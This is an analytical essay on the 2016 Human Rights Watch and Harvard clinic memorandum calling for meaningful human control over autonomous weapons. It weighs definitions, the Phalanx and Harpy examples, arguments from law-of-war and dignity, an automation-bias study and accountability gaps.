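# "Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control": the 2016 memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic

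## What the memorandum is and what it asks states to do

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) is a 16-page memorandum about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once switched on. Human Rights Watch, which investigates human rights abuses internationally, published it with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, where students work on human rights law and policy. Its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, worked for both. The two organisations argue that humans should keep "meaningful" control over selecting and attacking targets, and that states should therefore ban weapons that lack such control.

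Docherty wrote the memorandum for diplomats, who met at the United Nations in Geneva on 11 April 2016 to begin a week of talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", their official term. It was the third informal meeting of experts on the subject under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The treaty then had 122 member states, according to the press release that Human Rights Watch (2016) issued with the memorandum. It also gave campaigners a precedent, because its members had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them (Human Rights Watch, *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, 2020). The April meeting could not take formal decisions, but it could recommend further work to a review conference that December. Formal talks began in 2017.

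Human Rights Watch also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 60 non-governmental organisations that had pressed for a pre-emptive ban since April 2013. By November of that year, 117 CCW members had agreed to hold a first experts' meeting, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014). The memorandum builds on that report and two other longer studies by the same two organisations. *Losing Humanity* (2012) made their original case for a ban, *Shaking the Foundations* covered human rights and dignity, and *Mind the Gap* (2015) covered the obstacles to holding anyone responsible under criminal or civil law for what such a weapon does.

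### The claim and the definition

In the memorandum, Docherty argues that humans should control individual attacks and that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. She recommends that states adopt a binding international instrument prohibiting the development, production and use of these weapons, along with national laws or policies that do the same.

The memorandum uses "fully autonomous weapon" and "killer robot" interchangeably for a weapon that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The control in question is over the weapon's "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, a term Docherty takes from the International Committee of the Red Cross. A drone is therefore not a killer robot just because it takes off and navigates by itself.

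The memorandum takes its account of what people must control from Article 36, the British organisation that coined the phrase "meaningful human control". On this account, people must decide "when, where and how weapons are used", against what or whom, and with what effects. The requirement about effects is hard to meet if taken literally, since even a gunner who aims a shell by hand cannot determine everything it will do. Article 36 (2016) acknowledges in a background paper for the April meeting that users of existing weapons already face some uncertainty about the results.

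Docherty also calls for human control over each individual attack. It would not be enough for a general to approve an operation and leave machines to find the targets within it. "Attack" is a legal term here. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack", among other things, to verify that the target is a military one and to call the attack off if it is not. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) infer from this, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that human judgement has to come at the tactical level and that a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They admit that nobody has defined the size of an attack in practical terms. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, but how far apart those may be in space or time is an open question. They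 worry that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single approval covers what used to be many separate decisions.

### Three weapons

Docherty does not name drones, automatic defence guns or loitering munitions in the memorandum, so readers have to infer how it applies to them from the definition and from what the two organisations wrote elsewhere.

A remotely piloted drone is clearly under human control, because the pilot chooses the target and fires, performing both critical functions in every attack. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) accordingly lists armed drones as "human-in-the-loop" weapons, and the 2016 press release describes fully autonomous weapons as a step beyond them. Human control is less certain if software proposes the targets and the pilot only approves them. Roff and Moyes hold that someone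 who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any real sense. Docherty would surely agree, but the memorandum contains no test for whether a person has made a decision or merely approved the software's.

A ship's automatic close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, is harder to classify. Its sensors detect an incoming missile and the gun fires at once. Nobody picks out that particular missile, so the gun looks like a killer robot on a literal reading of "control over individual attacks". The two organisations never wanted to ban it. In 2013 they called such systems "automatic" rather than autonomous because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. Docherty (2020), in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of questions and answers for the Campaign, instead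 wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Her reasons are that they work within tight parameters, operate in relatively controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and can be overridden by a human.

That is a sensible result, but it changes what control means. The crew controls the gun by limiting where it works and what it can shoot at, rather than by choosing each target. The override may make little difference when the whole engagement takes seconds. In 2013 the organisations themselves classed a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision of it was only nominal.

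The third weapon is a loitering munition that searches a wide area for radars. The Israeli Harpy, which finds and destroys enemy radars in this way, was already in service in 2016. A post on Just Security, a law and policy site, said that autonomous weapons did not generally exist but called the Harpy a notable exception. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* reports that the defence analyst Paul Scharre treats loitering munitions as fully autonomous. He contrasts them with homing missiles, which a person directs and which have only a short flight in which to find the target. But makers advertise most loitering munitions as needing an operator to authorise each strike, according to *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, which distinguishes the Harpy from the others for that reason.

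The memorandum does not settle whether the person who launches a Harpy has meaningful control. That person chooses the area, the moment of launch and the type of target, but the munition selects which radar it hits and when, and the radar may be one that nobody knew about at launch. Human Rights Watch stated in April 2016 that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet". If that is right, the Harpy must be under meaningful control, and a good deal of machine selection is acceptable. If the Harpy is not under such control, killer robots had already existed for years.

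Article 36 comes closest to offering a method for judging control. It argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer flight make a weapon less predictable and so reduce control. In its example, a commander who knows the ground may reasonably let a weapon strike each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles within a bounded area. As the group spreads out, the commander knows less about the area, and at some point can no longer reasonably make a legal judgement about the attack. Article 36 does not specify that point, and says that existing law does not either. The question has since become more pressing. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military technology, describes a munition that armed forces could now build, which would fly to an area, check what it detects against an image classifier, and destroy the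 first Russian tank it recognises.

The Harpy raises another difficulty for a ban on development and production. The same munition could fly briefly over a missile battery that its users have mapped, or for much longer over a district they know little about. Human control differs greatly between the two flights, but such a ban has to be based on the hardware, which is the same in both.

### The objection that the term is vague

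Docherty concedes that "meaningful human control" lacks an agreed meaning. To make it a useful standard, she writes, states "will have to agree on a clear and shared definition". *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), shows that states could accept the same wording but interpret it differently. One state might require informed human approval of every action, another might require only an operator who watches and can veto, and a third might hold that people exercise enough control when they write the program. Human Rights Watch and the clinic had made a similar complaint in 2013, when they criticised a US directive for demanding "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining what was appropriate.

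Article 36 replies that critics have fixed on the wrong word. "Appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same work undone, and "meaningful" merely signals that states still have to do it. In a later paper, *Evaluating human control*, the organisation calls the whole phrase a placeholder. This is candid, and it disposes of the suggestion that a better adjective would help. But a placeholder gives a weapons designer nothing to work with, so the reply is only as good as whatever fills the space. Article 36 proposed four "key elements" for the April 2016 meeting:

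- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- users who have accurate information about the result they want, the weapon itself and the setting in which it will operate;
- a timely decision by a human to act, and some means of timely intervention afterwards;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Moyes, who was managing partner of Article 36, set out the same four elements in more detail in a briefing paper with Roff. They say a system should degrade safely when it malfunctions, and its operator should be able to question it about its goals and reasoning. Control should start in design and training and continue after the fighting, through procedures for assigning responsibility. Some of the detail weakens the standard, though. Roff and Moyes require a human to start the process, but they allow the later intervention to come from "another system, process, or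 human", so one computer halting another would meet that part of the test. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. They also decline to say how much of each element is enough, and call the choice of where to draw the line political.

An earlier list, in Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), is less demanding. They want operators to make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to be sure the action is lawful, and have proper training on a well-tested weapon. They leave out a power to stop the weapon after launch because, as Crootof quotes them, the inability to call back a projectile is as old as the thrown rock. A definition that required full awareness of the target area and a means of rapid cancellation would outlaw many weapons armies already use, including precision-guided munitions that may spare civilians.

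Crootof thinks such lists help, although they shift the dispute to the meaning of words like "sufficient" and "proper". She also sees a use for vagueness, because states can often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life. The existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature is no more exact. Her condition is that nobody may read the term in a way that puts control ahead of the established duties to protect civilians, or that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. This seems the best defence of the phrase as a basis for negotiation. It is a weaker defence of the phrase as the basis for a prohibition, because a government needs to know whether a design is legal before it spends money on it.

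Docherty returned to the problem in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a proposal she prepared for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It sorts the components of control into three groups. Decision-making components concern the operator, who should understand the surroundings and the system and have time to deliberate. Technological components are features of the weapon, such as reliability and a way for a human to intervene after activation. Operational components limit how long the weapon runs, the area it covers and the types of target it can attack. This improves on the memorandum, and the operational group explains the verdict on Phalanx. But no single component suffices, and the proposal does not specify which ones a treaty should require. Human Rights Watch kept the same three groups in October 2020, again without setting minimum values.

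### The objection that the argument is circular

The memorandum's central claim is partly true by definition. If a fully autonomous weapon is one that lacks meaningful human control, then banning such weapons preserves that control, and requiring control rules out the weapons. Crootof observed in 2016 that advocates of a ban had begun to define the weapons this way. In 2013 the organisations used a less circular definition, under which the weapons select and engage targets "without human intervention". That definition came close to including Phalanx, so they put "automatic" weapons in a separate category.

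A rule that is circular in this way can still have content. Courts apply laws against dangerous driving, which have the same form. The practical problem is that Crootof's third state, which regards programming as control, could support the ban and still build every weapon it had planned, because it would not consider any of them fully autonomous.

Article 36 deliberately defines the weapons by their lack of human control. It wants states to start with weapons that have "elements of autonomy" and then ask which of them, by design or by manner of use, lack the necessary human control. Negotiators would then spend more time on the human role and less on guesses about future machines. This approach gives the talks a direction, but states still can't settle which weapons the definition covers until they decide what control requires.

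The 2019 proposal is less circular because it defines its scope by a technical fact. The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs, whatever anyone thinks about control. Among these, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots would prohibit systems that by their nature escape control, for instance because they are too complex for their users to understand. It also suggests banning systems that target people, even where humans have meaningful control, which the 2016 argument could not have supported. All other systems would fall under rules about their use, so they would not have to be judged on hardware alone.

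Under this scheme, the treaty would not cover an ordinary piloted drone, because a person selects the target. It would cover Phalanx but probably place no new restriction on it. It would also cover the Harpy. Because the Harpy targets radars rather than people, its legality would depend largely on how long it may fly and how wide an area it may search, limits that the proposal leaves for states to negotiate.

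## The moral and legal reasoning for human control

The memorandum gives states one moral and several legal reasons to insist on meaningful human control, along with an argument about accountability. Some of these arguments rest on things that machines do badly, so better machines would weaken them, while others would apply even to a machine that never broke the law. The memorandum does not separate the two kinds, but the difference matters for a permanent ban, which would lose part of its justification as the technology improved.

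### Judgement, empathy and dignity

The moral case starts from the premise that a decision to kill requires "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. On this view, humans have this ability because they have reason. A machine could process any amount of data on lawful and unlawful attacks and still lack it, so a human must decide. Docherty takes the idea from the Holy See, which told a CCW meeting in 2015 that prudential judgment "cannot be put into algorithms". She makes the more cautious claim that it would be "very difficult" for a weapon to exercise it. Technical progress could therefore weaken her argument, and AI systems have become much better since 2016 at applying a general principle to an unfamiliar case.

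A second argument is that machines lack empathy. People feel the weight of killing, and this sometimes stops them, so an army that hands the decision to a machine loses a check on killing. Docherty quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote in 2013 that delegating the decision rules out "a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible". With the last few words, Heyns concedes that soldiers often have no such moment.

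The empathy argument is partly a claim that human emotion saves lives in war, and the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher dispute that claim in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They were replying to the two organisations' 2012 report rather than to the memorandum, but the argument had changed little in between. They accept that emotion can restrain soldiers but answer that it also drives atrocities, as in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. Neither side gives figures to show whether emotion prevents more deaths in war than it causes.

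A different kind of argument, based on dignity, is that whoever takes a life should be able to grasp what that life is worth. An inanimate machine cannot, so on this view letting it decide wrongs the person it kills, even if that person was a lawful target whom a soldier would have shot anyway. Better sensors would not remove this objection. But it is hard to find the moral difference between the soldier who fires and the people who program and launch a weapon to make the same lawful attack. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not contemplate the worth of the people there either. The argument also applies only to weapons that kill people. It is no reason to ban a machine that shoots down missiles, although the memorandum's definition could cover one.

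### The freedom not to shoot

In a recent defence of human control, *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law of war as well as soldiers do, or better. They still object to the weapons because that law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to, so a soldier can always decline. They give the example of George Orwell, who held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when he saw an enemy soldier running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not feel like shooting him.

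On this view, dignity depends more on choice than on compassion. A soldier can choose to step outside the role that war assigns him, and his enemy can have some hope that he will. Mercy may come from principle, pity or whim, so the objection that human emotions can lead to cruelty as well as mercy does not defeat the argument. Shany and Shereshevsky add the practical worry that if machines attack every target the law allows, a war in which armies use permitted force selectively could become one in which they use all of it, all the time.

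The practical worry is the weaker half of the argument. An army need not program a weapon to attack whenever the law permits, and Schmitt and Thurnher expect commanders to set stricter thresholds, as they already do in rules of engagement for troops. An army could program a machine to spare soldiers who are running away, but not to have the unplanned change of heart that saved the man in the trench, so the argument is right that automation removes something. How much it removes depends on the weapon being replaced. An infantryman with a rifle has many chances to relent, while the crew of a long-range missile launcher has few, all of them before anyone can see the details that might prompt mercy.

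Shany and Shereshevsky do not claim to have found an absolute prohibition either. They accept that a dramatic reduction in civilian suffering could outweigh the loss of choice, and that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their case. They conclude that the army that wants the weapon should bear the burden of proof, which is a much weaker demand than the memorandum's.

### Distinction and proportionality

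The law-of-war arguments depend more on what machines can do. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Docherty argues that a human has to take part in this decision because it often depends on subtle cues, such as tone of voice and body language. Humans can read these cues because they identify with other humans, but machines would have difficulty reading them.

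Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught at the US Naval War College but wrote in a personal capacity, answer that critics confuse whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if no one could ever use it lawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or operate from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes. On this view, the need to read cues is a reason to keep such machines out of towns, but not to ban them everywhere.

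They add that humans often attack without reading any cues. The US Navy's Phoenix air-to-air missile, for example, had a range of more than 100 nautical miles. People who do look can still make mistakes. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, took them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

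The example of the empty desert is enough to defeat the claim that autonomous weapons can never satisfy the rule of distinction, since there are no civilians there. It doesn't answer Docherty's point about surrender, because tank crews in the desert may climb out to surrender. Schmitt and Thurnher correctly observe that the law already forbids attacking people who have surrendered, but they do not explain how a machine with such limited powers of recognition would detect a surrender.

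Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Docherty argues that this requires a reasonable commander to weigh moral and legal considerations case by case, and that a machine cannot make that judgement. Schmitt and Thurnher separate estimating civilian harm from assessing military advantage. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with a formal method that accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside, and a computer could run this method. Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on context. For example, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying the same tank far from the front.

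Their solution is for a human to set a limit on civilian casualties in advance. They suggest that in a high-intensity war it would generally be reasonable to accept one civilian casualty for destroying an enemy tank. The commander could raise or lower the limit before launch, or during the mission if communications allowed, and would not send the machine if the limit was wrong. They concede that machines are unlikely to judge military advantage well on their own any time soon, but under their proposal humans would still make the judgement the law requires, at an earlier stage. According to Human Rights Watch, Israel argued similarly in Geneva in 2014 that human judgement already enters at the design, testing and deployment of a weapon, and that a separate requirement of control was unnecessary.

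The dispute is largely about timing. Docherty wants human judgement to inform the use of force "in a specific instance", while her critics accept judgement made in advance about a class of instances. By the critics' own reasoning, that judgement cannot come too early. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the longer a weapon operates after a human last programmed it, the more likely it is to do something its commander did not foresee, and the less reasonable it was to launch it. Article 36 draws much the same conclusion about long flights over wide areas. Both positions lead to limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, which a treaty could set without banning the hardware.

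Schmitt and Thurnher's boldest claim is that banning autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. The law requires an attacker to choose the means that will cause least harm to civilians without sacrificing military advantage. An army could therefore use an autonomous weapon only if no other available system would achieve the same result with less civilian harm. A ban would make a difference only in those cases, some of which would involve a machine that had better sensors than a crewed aircraft, or that could wait for the enemy to fire first because no soldier's life would be at risk. The logic is sound, but Schmitt and Thurnher had no evidence of how often such cases would arise, and by their own account the weapons were still at the design stage. They also rely on commanders to compare the options honestly under pressure, though elsewhere they doubt that kind of human performance.

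### The Martens Clause and the right to life

Docherty invokes the Martens Clause because no existing rule specifically addresses weapons without human control. The clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" in cases that treaties do not cover. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes humanity as requiring compassion and an ability to protect. Machines cannot feel compassion, so human control is needed to apply the principle of humanity when choosing targets. This premise, like the one about dignity, would hold however accurate the weapons became.

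Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the Martens Clause only fills gaps, and that treaties and custom now regulate weapons so thoroughly that few gaps remain. They consider it very unlikely that a future weapon could satisfy all those rules and still be unlawful under the clause alone. Shany and Shereshevsky are more sympathetic, because the law of war does not address human control, but they see dangers in relying on the clause. States may ignore an obligation that lawyers derive from general principles. Military lawyers can also argue this way from the principle of military necessity, and so justify more harm than current rules allow. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer states to write a new rule, as the memorandum also recommends. The Martens Clause supports that recommendation better than it supports the claim that a rule already exists.

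The memorandum makes a similar argument from human rights. International law forbids arbitrary killing by the state, in policing as well as in war. Deciding whether force is necessary takes human perception and judgement, so a killing without human control risks being arbitrary. Docherty cites a 2015 general comment in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that police "must remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force", and that in war any machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". Docherty also cites a 2016 report in which two UN special rapporteurs repeated the point about policing and recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control.

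These two authorities are not fully independent, because Heyns was one of the two rapporteurs and, as Shany and Shereshevsky note, also helped to draft the African Commission's comment. He later sat with Shany on the UN Human Rights Committee when it adopted its own, more cautious general comment on the right to life. In it, the Committee says that states should not develop and use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless someone has established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. The agreement among these bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though Heyns's influence does not make their argument wrong.

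When judging conduct in battle, courts normally give the law of war priority over human rights law, and the law of war lets soldiers kill enemy combatants without showing that each death was necessary. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law can still govern the question of human control because the law of war does not address it, much as scholars have argued about privacy. They admit that states may not accept this. The argument is stronger for policing, where the law of war does not apply.

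### Whether the human in charge exercises judgement

Shany and Shereshevsky require only that a human be formally able to refuse, so they exempt software that recommends targets, even if officers nearly always follow it. Docherty requires more, writing that meaningful human control "guarantees that human perception and judgment inform the decision". This is a factual claim about how people behave, and researchers can test part of it.

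Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people's willingness to defer to AI varied with how much they knew about it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or under and had some university education.

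In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, going by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right. The table gives the share of rounds in which participants changed their answer.

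| Advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From an adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The overall rates are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the ratio between the groups is more reliable than the levels. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public barely did. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed the right answer, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials.

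Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI help people to trust machines appropriately, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for much of the gap may be that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their minds. In the untimed practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The two groups also took the test three years apart.

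Participants did not simply adopt whatever the machine told them, which is encouraging for the memorandum's case. But they had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer using targeting software may see the machine's suggestion first and may have to get through many of them in a shift. The experiment also tested only recognition, which bears on distinction, and not mercy or the weighing of civilian lives. Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so better software could make human supervision worse.

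Combat is a harder test, and the data on it are much poorer. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility. An investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but its results had not been released when The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, or by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. The part that AI played therefore remains officially unknown.

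People involved in the unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises that report, but its headline gives AI as the only cause. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this is an informed opinion rather than a finding.

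If these accounts are right, the memorandum's ban would not have prevented the strike, because Maven recommends targets and people decide whether to attack them. The case suggests that people can approve a strike without exercising judgement. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Using fewer people removes some who might have noticed that a building was now a school. Yet the strike can't show that AI caused the error, since old images would have misled a human analyst too, and a single disaster can't show how often either kind of targeting fails. The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence.

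## Accountability and the precedents in existing law

Investigators of the Minab strike can look for a person who approved it. Docherty argues in the memorandum that if a fully autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully, there would be no such person, and the law could not hold anyone responsible. Docherty calls this an "accountability gap".

She argues that a machine cannot commit a crime, because a crime requires intent as well as an act, and a machine has no intent. Punishing it would also be pointless, since it cannot suffer or be deterred. The operator is not directly liable, because the machine acted independently. The doctrine of command responsibility holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them, but in most cases the commander of a fully autonomous weapon could do neither.

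Docherty argues that a requirement of human control would close the accountability gap. An operator who chooses when the weapon fires is liable for that choice, and a commander who understands how the decision is made and can stop an unlawful attack is liable for letting it happen. She adds that courts could then convict a commander for using a weapon without such control, even if its use was otherwise lawful. This last point is appealing because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone foresaw a killing. But it depends on a definition of control that states have not yet agreed on, and a criminal court needs a more exact definition than a diplomatic conference does.

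### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), the longer study behind this argument, Docherty sets out four obstacles to convicting a commander:

- A subordinate must have committed a crime, which a machine without intent cannot do.
- The commander must have known of the crime or had reason to know. Without direct knowledge, a prosecutor needs earlier warning signs. It is unclear whether one machine's error puts a commander on notice about every machine with the same software.
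- The commander must have been able to prevent or punish the crime. A machine may act too fast for anyone to stop it, or lose its communications link, and nobody can punish it afterwards.
- The commander must have had effective control of the subordinate, which fails for much the same reasons.

She argues that this creates an "accountability-free period" before a weapon's first known failure. If a human soldier commits a crime his commander could not have expected, a court can still try the soldier.

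Most of these obstacles arise only if the law treats the weapon as a soldier. If it is just a weapon, the person who launches it carries out the attack, and no court needs to look for a guilty subordinate. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines whether a strike is the machine's act or a human's. Docherty replies in *Mind the Gap* that the answer makes no difference, because the operator is still unlikely to have foreseen the civilian deaths. Her argument then depends more on what the operator could foresee than on who was in control.

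The main objection to this is that launching a weapon whose behaviour you cannot predict may already be a crime. War crimes must be "willful", which Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, takes to cover recklessness as well as intent. A commander who sent a machine with a record of misidentifying people into a crowded town would surely be reckless. In *Mind the Gap*, Docherty applies a stricter test, asking whether the decision to deploy the weapon amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately. She discusses recklessness only as a ground for civil suits, and says that commanders are not liable for negligently failing to find things out. Yet the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the memorandum quotes in a footnote, covers a commander who "should have known" of the crimes, and that seems easier to prove.

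But recklessness does not close the gap completely. Crootof herself expects that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that a guilty state of mind is hard to prove when the cause was a learning algorithm, a misread sensor or a malfunction. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, list many possible suspects, from commanders, supervisors and manufacturers to engineers, programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon. Each could plead a limited role and the complexity of the system.

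The gap is therefore widest when a good weapon fails for the first time and narrowest when everyone knows the weapon is bad. This makes the gap less alarming than it first appears, because the rare failure of a well-tested weapon is an accident, and Crootof thinks nobody should face criminal punishment for one. Soldiers who make honest mistakes do not normally commit war crimes either. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes that the law must always leave mistakes in war unaccounted for, whether or not AI caused them. If Bo is right, states could reform the law on mistakes for both people and machines, which a ban on one class of weapon would not do.

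### Lawsuits and the responsibility of states

Docherty also considers whether victims could sue. She concentrates on the United States, where plaintiffs generally have the best chance, and finds that suing would be almost impossible even there. The government is immune from claims over policy choices, combat and acts in foreign countries, and its contractors share much of this protection. A claim that the weapon was defective would also be hard to prove, because the law of war permits some civilian deaths, so a death does not prove that the machine malfunctioned.

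Her own example weakens the argument. A human crew decided to fire when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, yet the passengers' heirs could not sue the United States or the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence weapon, because both were immune. An existing ban on autonomous weapons would not have changed that outcome.

Docherty concedes in *Mind the Gap* that, under international law, responsibility for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts would fall "relatively easily" on the state that used it. But she argues that this is not enough, because punishing individuals deters others, satisfies victims and avoids blaming a whole people. She quotes the Nuremberg tribunal, which held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". For similar reasons, she rejects a no-fault scheme, like those for vaccine injuries, that would pay victims without blaming anyone.

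In *War Torts*, Crootof proposes a stronger alternative, that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons. Tort law developed in a similar way to deal with the accidents of the Industrial Revolution. She considers a successful ban unlikely and possibly harmful. Unlike a no-fault scheme, her proposal would establish that the state had done wrong. It would not satisfy a victim who wants someone imprisoned, but after a genuine accident there may be nobody who deserves prison. It would also give governments a financial reason to test their weapons, if victims could enforce it.

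Akkus (2020) observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* that autonomous weapons leave a digital record that could help bring criminals to justice, although he still concludes that the accountability gap is real. Human control makes a conviction possible but does not ensure that anyone investigates. The accountability argument is a good reason for states to require testing, records and a named person responsible for each launch, but a weaker reason for them to ban the weapons.

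### Effective control

Docherty next argues that international law already uses the concept of control, so states could readily apply it to weapons. One of her main examples is "effective control", the test for whether a state is responsible for the acts of a private armed group.

The test comes from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. Nicaragua complained that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had selected their targets and planned their operations. In 1986 the court ruled that the American involvement unlawfully interfered in Nicaragua's affairs. But it held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' own violations only if it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred, and found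 that the United States did not have such control. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the court added that a state must have effective control over each operation, not just over the group's "overall actions".

In the memorandum, Docherty compares the test of effective control over operations from Nicaragua v. United States with human control over individual attacks. The comparison is inexact, because one operation can include many attacks, and she says elsewhere that control over operations is not enough. A bigger difficulty is that the test relieved the United States of responsibility for what the contras did, and would do the same for anyone whose control fell just short of its demanding threshold. If the law treated weapons the same way, an army could reduce its liability by reducing its control, which is the problem Docherty wants to solve.

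Courts would rarely need the effective control test for autonomous weapons. A state's armed forces are among its organs, and it is responsible for what its organs do regardless of how closely it controlled them. Docherty notes the rule about state organs in a footnote but does not say what it means for her argument. The Nicaragua case includes a better parallel. As Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* recalls, the court found that the United States had broken customary law by failing to give notice that it was mining Nicaraguan harbours. It did so even though nobody chose which ships the mines would hit. Effective control would matter if a government gave autonomous weapons to a militia, and there the test would again tend to protect the government.

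Command responsibility also uses the phrase "effective control", but in a different sense. A commander has effective control over subordinates if he can prevent or punish their crimes, and he does not have to choose their targets. Applied to machines, this test would allow a commander to leave the choice of target to the weapon as long as he could call it off. Akkus draws on the courts' control tests but reaches a much stricter definition, under which a weapon should be unable to select or attack a target without human input. Phalanx would not meet this definition when firing automatically. The case law evidently does not settle how much control over a weapon is enough.

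Both doctrines also differ in purpose from the rule Docherty needs, which would make the absence of control itself the offence. They treat control as a condition of liability, so a person who lacked it has a defence.

### Pollution, germs and gas

Environmental law comes closer to such a rule because it makes control a duty. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to "prevent, reduce and control" marine pollution, and other treaties regulate the movement of hazardous waste across borders. States meet these duties through legislation, monitoring, enforcement and liability. Docherty suggests they could do the same for weapons.

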